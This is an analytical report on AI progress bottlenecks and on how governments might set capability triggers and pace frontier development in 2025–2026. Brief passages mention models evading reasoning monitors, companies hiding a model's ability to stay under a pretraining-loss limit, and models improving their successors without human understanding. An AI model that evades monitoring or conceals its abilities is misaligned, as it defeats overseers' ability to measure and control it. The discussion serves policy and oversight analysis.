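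OpenAI had already found another way to improve its models. Two months before the reports, it had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, which had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored far higher on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's ECI. An analyst who forecast slower AI progress from the reports would have been roughly right about OpenAI's pretraining in 2025 but wrong about the models people used. The ECI's trend had steepened in April 2024 and stayed steep.

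The fast fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 suggests that the plateau was at least partly a pause in building better base models. Loss alone doesn't show whether a company has stopped getting returns or has put its effort elsewhere. A better indicator would be the reduction in loss for each tenfold increase in training compute, but a company would have to disclose its loss and its training compute.

### Was reinforcement learning a one-off gain?

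Progress moved to reinforcement learning, which had used little compute until then, so it had a lot of room to grow. Suppose a company starts by spending 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Every six months, it increases its reinforcement learning compute tenfold and doubles its pretraining compute. The two are equal after about 17 months. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the company's total compute, unless the company cuts back on pretraining.

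Some developers reached that point quickly. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". If the gains came mainly from catching up in compute, progress should have slowed within about a year, but neither the ECI nor METR's index shows a slowdown in 2026.

That doesn't rule out a one-off gain, because pretraining improved faster over the same period and could have made up for a smaller contribution from reinforcement learning. To check, an analyst could repeat Ivanov's comparison of models with the same pretraining loss but different release dates. If newer models gained much less at the same loss, that would suggest the gains from reinforcement learning were running out.

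### Chips

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several limits would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across a network of sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Text, images, video and audio | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in computing and in passing data between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

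Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible, about 4,000 times the largest run at the time. It expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chips.

The chip forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100%, and new chips to get 44% faster each year. At those rates, chip makers would add 1.9 to 2.9 times as much computing power each year as the year before. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

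A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need almost 20 million H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024) or the equivalent in newer chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI keeps quadrupling its computing power every year, it will pass 20 million in autumn 2027, although it will need many of those chips to serve customers.

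Chips were still scarce, and the shortage moved from one component to another, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes. From late 2024 to early 2025, supply was limited most by advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. After the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging lines, high-bandwidth memory became the scarcest component. All three companies that make it had effectively sold out by May 2026, and some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced processors to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

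Processors have been less of a problem than packaging or memory because AI chips use only a small share of the most advanced ones. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. These companies can still get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they no longer have that option for memory.

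Rental prices are a good indicator of a chip shortage, because chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. In spring 2026, the hourly rental price of an AI chip was up about 30%. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it was growing 3.4-fold. Newer chips have since helped, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, still well below tenfold. Companies have responded by rationing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes usage limits on monthly subscriptions and a smaller default model at Anthropic.

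Developers haven't used the extra chips for training runs as large as the forecast allowed. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest run had grown fourfold a year from 2024, it would have passed that size in spring 2026 and reached about 1.3 × 10^27 by the end of the year. Companies now disclose less, so larger runs may exist. But Anthropic's smaller runs show that a leading developer can use its chips for other work, such as experiments and serving customers, and still advance the frontier.

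### Electricity and places to build

Electricity needs grow more slowly than computing power because chips become more efficient. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts (MW) including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a switch to less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. The power needed would therefore grow by a factor of

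5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

to about 6 gigawatts (GW), five times the output of a large nuclear reactor.

In 2024, Epoch AI thought single sites of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had already reached 1,037 MW by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site would reach 5 GW in autumn 2028.

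Construction plans suggest that the largest site's computing power will grow more slowly. It doubled every seven months up to mid-2026, but the plans Epoch AI listed at the time showed no site beating the July 2026 record until October 2027. By January 2028, the largest site would have about 3.4 times the computing power of the July 2026 record holder, which is a doubling every ten months. Unlisted sites could make up the difference, because Epoch AI's database covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

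The electricity grid is slow to expand. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited about five years for a connection. Yet companies have taken the largest data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. One way to do this is to use sites that already have power connections and permits, though the number of such sites is limited. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites for Anthropic from several developers who already controlled both. Three of those developers, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, had previously used their grid connections to mine bitcoin.

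A lack of electricity has already held back at least one large company, Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that it had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. That fits Epoch AI's expectation that electricity would be the tightest limit, but the memory shortage of 2026 suggests the tightest limit is chips. Different companies can face different limits at the same time.

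Local opposition could lengthen the delays. Residents object to data centres over electricity bills, water and noise, and a council can refuse a permit even to a well-funded developer. Epoch AI noted in its 2024 study that politics could block power plants and transmission lines, but did not estimate the effect separately. The largest sites take up to two years to build, so opposition that began in 2026 would barely affect the capacity running that year. The first sign would be a rise in the planned megawatts that developers cancel or move elsewhere.

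### Money

Epoch AI's 2024 study left open whether anyone would pay for such large training runs. It suggested that investors might be persuaded if a model such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by February 2026 the company's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion. That figure covers all of OpenAI's products and is a rate, not a year's total, but it is close to the revenue Epoch AI described. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026.

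Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys chips designed by Google, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The guaranteed debt pays less partly because of Broadcom's guarantee and partly because its lenders are repaid first.

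The Information argues the opposite, that money is replacing computing power as the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and puts the total investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies with far less cash than Microsoft or Google. Money may well limit companies like these while Anthropic can still borrow what it needs.

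In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then depend more on borrowing or savings. A rise in the interest rate on debt without a supplier's guarantee would be a useful early sign of trouble, because lenders without that guarantee lose money first if an AI company can't pay.

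### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score each attempt, but judging a research plan takes an expert's time, and the plan's value may not be clear for years. In 2024, Epoch AI warned that synthetic data might stop improving where checking was imperfect. It also thought this problem could be overcome, because reviewing a paper is usually easier than writing one, and AI models were already about as good as people at some kinds of evaluation.

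Evidence since then favours the warning. METR's November results showed that models were still poor at grading arguments, and a model that can't reliably recognise good work in a field can't supply the missing scores. Naam also found a widening gap between benchmark-based time horizons and OpenAI's real research tasks, as one would expect if models were improving faster at tidy, checkable work.

To see whether this limit persists, testers could give each new model two sets of tasks of similar length in the same field, one marked by a computer and the other by experts who don't know who did the work. If the gap between the two scores narrowed, developers would have found a way to train on judgement. METR's first results provide a starting point, but more measurements are needed to show a trend.

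### Experiments

Some research steps take a fixed amount of time, however capable the researcher. A clinical trial that follows patients for three years takes at least that long, even if an AI model designed the drug quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that any drug approved by 2030 is already in development. It predicts that physical research will advance proportionally less than digital research by then, but adds that faster digital work would give companies strong reasons to speed up the physical steps.

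AI research, where an experiment usually means training a model, shows signs of a similar limit. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher almost levelled off in 2026 even as researchers' use of AI rose sharply, but that alone doesn't show that chips were the limit. Waiting times would be better evidence, because if proposed experiments wait longer each month for chips or laboratory space, testing has become the slow step.

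### The record so far

| Warning | Outcome by December 2026 | What developers relied on instead |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text runs out before 2026 | Bypassed | Synthetic data and reinforcement learning |
| Training uses all public text between 2026 and 2032 | Open | Smaller runs than forecast |
| Pretraining stops bringing large gains | True in 2025, then bypassed | Reinforcement learning |
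| Reinforcement learning is a one-off gain | Open | Faster gains from pretraining |
| Chip components run short | True | Higher prices and new factory lines |
| Electricity is the tightest limit | True for some companies | Sites with existing grid connections |
| Money runs short | Wrong so far for the leading companies | Debt with suppliers' guarantees |
| Models improve less at work that is hard to check | True so far | No general substitute yet |
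| Experiments hold back research | Open | More computer-based research |

Of the nine warnings, two came true, one came true for some companies, one has been wrong so far, and three remain open. Developers bypassed the other two. These counts depend on how broadly each warning is worded. But none of these limits visibly slowed the overall capability indices, so lowering a forecast because of any of them would have made it less accurate.

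One way to read this record is that people keep overcoming bottlenecks. A shortage raises prices and attracts money and talent to whatever is scarce, and forecasters can't list solutions that nobody has invented yet. In Epoch AI's recorded discussion *AI in 2040*, one speaker says that expected roadblocks to AI's spread through the economy "don't seem to exist in practice so far".

The other reading is that each escape used up a reserve. Reinforcement learning had room to grow because developers had spent so little on it, and cloud companies could pay for new data centres because they had large profits to draw on. The clearest reserve is computing power that frontier developers weren't yet using. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their combined share was rising. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each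 year while the world's triples, their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and would reach 100% in 2031, or in 2029 if the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

I find no contradiction between the two readings, because they apply to different kinds of input.

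The record of overcoming predicted bottlenecks is a fair guide to new training methods, which have no obvious ceiling. It is a less reliable guide to growth in computing power, because frontier developers can't use more than 100% of the world's chips. Once they approach that limit, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep that computing power quadrupling.

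Slower growth in computing power would slow AI progress but not stop it. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. Combined with fourfold yearly growth in computing power, that is equivalent to a 24-fold increase in computing power each year, or 4.6 doublings. If computing power grew only 1.5-fold a year, the combined gain would be ninefold, or 3.2 doublings, about 70% of the earlier pace. The actual slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

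## What should a government do when an indicator moves?

A government can decide in advance what it will do when an indicator reaches a certain value, or it can treat each movement as new evidence and decide at the time. Company safety policies mostly take the first approach, while Sarma and colleagues at RAND prefer the second. The choice matters most when a capability is growing fast, because officials may run out of time to respond while they argue about what a reading means.

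### Fixed triggers or continuing assessment

Some AI developers publish safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons. The frameworks link test results to decisions about developing or releasing a model.

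Pachocki wants something similar for the whole industry. Under his "common limits", developers would agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. For example, they might have to develop a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

People with very different expectations can agree on a fixed trigger, because no one has to do anything until the indicator reaches the agreed value. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, sees this as a strength of such "if-then commitments", but notes that they depend on accurate tests.

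Sarma and colleagues doubt that triggers would work in practice. AI has passed professional exams and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

The point about past milestones is weaker than it looks, because no government had promised to act when a model passed the bar exam. The point about disputes is stronger. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for faster AI research, but METR's estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. METR also reports that much of the evidence it saw inside Anthropic could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

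Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is a long way off if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. The first threshold may be close. METR's November measurements put recent models at about a working week, so two weeks is one doubling away, or roughly four months at the pace since 2023. The second is harder to judge, because people could argue for months about whether a project that Claude "leads" counts as substantially automated.

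They also suggest matching the response to the type of policy. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, which requires testing models before release. Support for research should continue whatever the indicators show. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, if governments have already built the systems to deliver it.

The two approaches conflict mainly over expensive actions. A government can make reviews automatic at little cost, and doing so stops officials from ignoring an unwelcome result. Blocking a training run could cost a company billions of dollars, which is a good reason to let someone check the measurement first.

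### How likely does the threat have to be?

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when a precaution is worthwhile, known as the cost-loss model. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. Taking it always costs C, while doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of the threat. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when

p > C / L

If a precaution costs one-twentieth of the loss it would prevent, an official should act whenever the probability of the threat is above 5%. At exactly 5%, the official would expect 19 false alarms for every real threat and would still break even, because 20 precautions cost as much as the one loss they prevent. If the precaution prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be 10%.

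The analyst in the earlier example thought there was a 20% chance that AI could attack a power grid within a year. A pass on the easier hacking test raised the estimate to 33%, and a pass on the harder one raised it to 80%. A failure on the easier test lowered it to 8%.

If the threshold for reviewing the grid's defences is 5%, the official should order the review without waiting for the easier test, since neither result would change the decision. If disconnecting the grid's control systems from the internet would cost 10 to prevent the same loss of 20, the threshold for doing so is 50%, and only a pass on the harder test would justify it. A single trigger for all responses would therefore come too late for the cheap ones or too early for the expensive ones.

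The rule doesn't account for the possibility that repeated false alarms may make people ignore the next warning, which is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher. It also leaves out that an official may be able to wait a month for better evidence, though waiting helps only if the precaution would still be ready in time.

### The argument against over-preparing

If the possible loss is large enough, the rule can justify almost any precaution. With a loss of 20,000 instead of 20, a precaution that costs 1 is worthwhile at any probability above 0.005%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. Sarma and colleagues make the same objection to arguments from catastrophic risk, which can be used to defend every extra safety measure.

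Officials may also underestimate the harm that regulation can do. Rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and restrictions on openly available models can concentrate power in a few firms. Some restrictions would also hamper defenders who use AI. These harms attract less attention than a disaster would because nobody can count the research that people never started.

Sarma and colleagues respond by favouring measures that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical staff and the capacity to test models. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started building these in the 2020s will have paid early for skills it needed anyway. This is a good argument for building a testing institute, but it doesn't apply to a limit on AI development, which could delay medicines and economic growth even if the danger never came.

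IFP proposes five conditions for policies on automated AI research. The policies should target serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if the risks prove small. They should also avoid penalising cautious companies and countries or creating powers that someone is likely to misuse. IFP thinks doing nothing is also risky, because a frightened public might demand a crude measure such as a ban on AI data centres.

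### How early must the alarm sound?

A threshold set at the dangerous level is useless if the response takes longer than the time remaining. If an ability doubles every D months and a response takes R months, the alarm must sound when the ability reaches

dangerous level × 2^(−R/D)

If an ability doubles every four months and the response takes 18 months, the ability will double 4.5 times before the response is ready. The threshold for starting the response must therefore be about 1/23 of the dangerous level. If officials receive test results two months after the developer has the model, the threshold falls to 1/32.

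If the dangerous level is a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, the alarm should sound at about seven hours. METR's central estimate was below seven hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and above it for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. But the interval for Opus 4.6 extended below seven hours, so officials couldn't have been sure that it had reached the alarm level.

The alarm also comes too late if progress speeds up after officials set it. Officials who need 18 months to respond would set the alarm at about a fifth of the dangerous level if they used the UK AI Security Institute's old doubling time of eight months for hacking tasks. With the institute's revised figure of 4.7 months, that alarm would give them less than 11 months' notice. A sevenfold speed-up, like the one Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss, would cut the notice from 18 months to about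 two and a half months.

If AI development were slower, an alarm could come later and still leave a government time to respond. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal waiting period during which companies couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

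The table shows how much such waits could help in the most favourable case. It assumes that a new generation normally arrives every six months and brings 1.5 doublings of ability, and that each wait delays the next generation by the full length of the wait.

| Wait after each generation | Resulting doubling time | Alarm level for an 18-month response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 1/23 of the dangerous level |
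| 14 days | 4.3 months | 1/18 |
| 60 days | 5.3 months | 1/10 |
| 90 days | 6.0 months | 1/8 |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei's main purpose, however, is to prevent a rapid cycle in which each model builds its successor without human understanding, and even a short wait interrupts that cycle.

A government can gain more by responding faster. If it drafted the legal powers, hired the staff and signed the contracts beforehand, and so cut its response time from 18 months to six, it could set the alarm at about a third of the dangerous level without any slowdown. A model at a third of the dangerous level is also much stronger evidence of a threat than one at 1/23 of that level.

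### When a measure becomes a limit

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A company competing on a leaderboard wants its model to look strong, but it has a reason to make the model look weak if a high score would prevent its release.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes ways a company could game a limit on pretraining loss. It could train its model to predict several fragments of text at once instead of the next one, or add training data that worsens the measured loss in a way that is hard to undo. The company might have honest reasons for either change, so an auditor could struggle to say what counts as cheating. The paper suggests that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to draw out any hidden ability.

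Companies can also obey a limit fully and put their effort into something it doesn't cover. Kaplan, for example, worries that a limit on loss would push development from pretraining into reinforcement learning. By the figures oaoage lists, an agreement not to go below a loss of 0.90 would have let OpenAI release o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 is less capable on Anthropic's index.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most planned AI laws assumed that better models would come from larger pretraining runs, just when companies were turning to models that use more computing for each answer.

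A limit may also lead to faster progress later. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues add that someone could steal those unused methods, or that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted. They still favour a limit, because the delay does harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

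Kaplan would combine three measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first would register gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss misses. But developers would still have to agree on how many measures must cross their thresholds before anyone acts. Suppose each measure catches 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Acting when any one crosses its threshold would catch about 99% of dangers but give a false alarm 27% of the time, while waiting for all three would cut false alarms to 0.1% but miss almost half the dangers.

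| Act when | Real dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure crosses | 99% | 27% |
| Two of the three cross | 90% | 3% |
| All three cross | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three measures would be better on both counts than relying on any one. The real benefit would be smaller, because a more capable model is probably also better at evading monitors and speeding up research.

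Someone outside the company also has to check the figures. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff, so that they can monitor key measurements and report incidents. METR's assessment suggests that access alone isn't enough for a public limit, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A government could require companies to show such evidence to an official body even when they keep it from competitors.

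Forecasts can change behaviour too. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and chip makers then planned around that rate. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind it. Similarly, a forecast that advanced AI is close may attract the money and talent that bring it closer.

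A warning can also lead officials to prevent the event it predicts. If they strengthen the power grid and no attack follows, the warning may look like a false alarm. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies. An agency could record the probability of an attack with and without the new defences, so that a later reviewer wouldn't count a successful defence as a forecasting error.

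### The 2026 pacing proposals and their critics

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI abilities should improve more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

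His November essay proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, the waiting period, and a general rule for pacing. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, describes the pacing rule as a set of capability thresholds. A company couldn't train or deploy a model above a threshold unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company would extend it if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. This approach is closer to RAND's continuing assessment than to a fixed trigger, except that the company makes the assessment itself.

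Some critics consider these steps far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that nobody could stop AI after six more generations of Claude, in which case six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports pacing but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

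Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he considers six weeks a substantial amount of time, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right about the race, a company that stopped alone would soon lose its influence over how others build AI. A law that covered every American developer would remove much of that disadvantage at home, but not against China.

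David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to the whole approach. In September he called fears about AI "a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He has also criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 training operations, arguing that it would burden smaller developers and help richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

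Sacks has a point about cost, but a threshold ten times higher would miss most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Exempting companies with low revenue, as California does for its main duties, would protect small developers without missing those models.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company may sincerely fear the technology and still benefit from rules that keep its rivals from catching up. Larsen and colleagues likewise want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies have kept to a limit, a role that Pachocki's proposal does not assign to anyone.

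IFP's version of pacing would give the government more of the work. Analysts would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research or into putting existing AI to use, so overall innovation need not slow. The government would need its own measurements to judge whether a company had crossed a threshold. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American testing centre, and a direct channel from its experts to senior officials.
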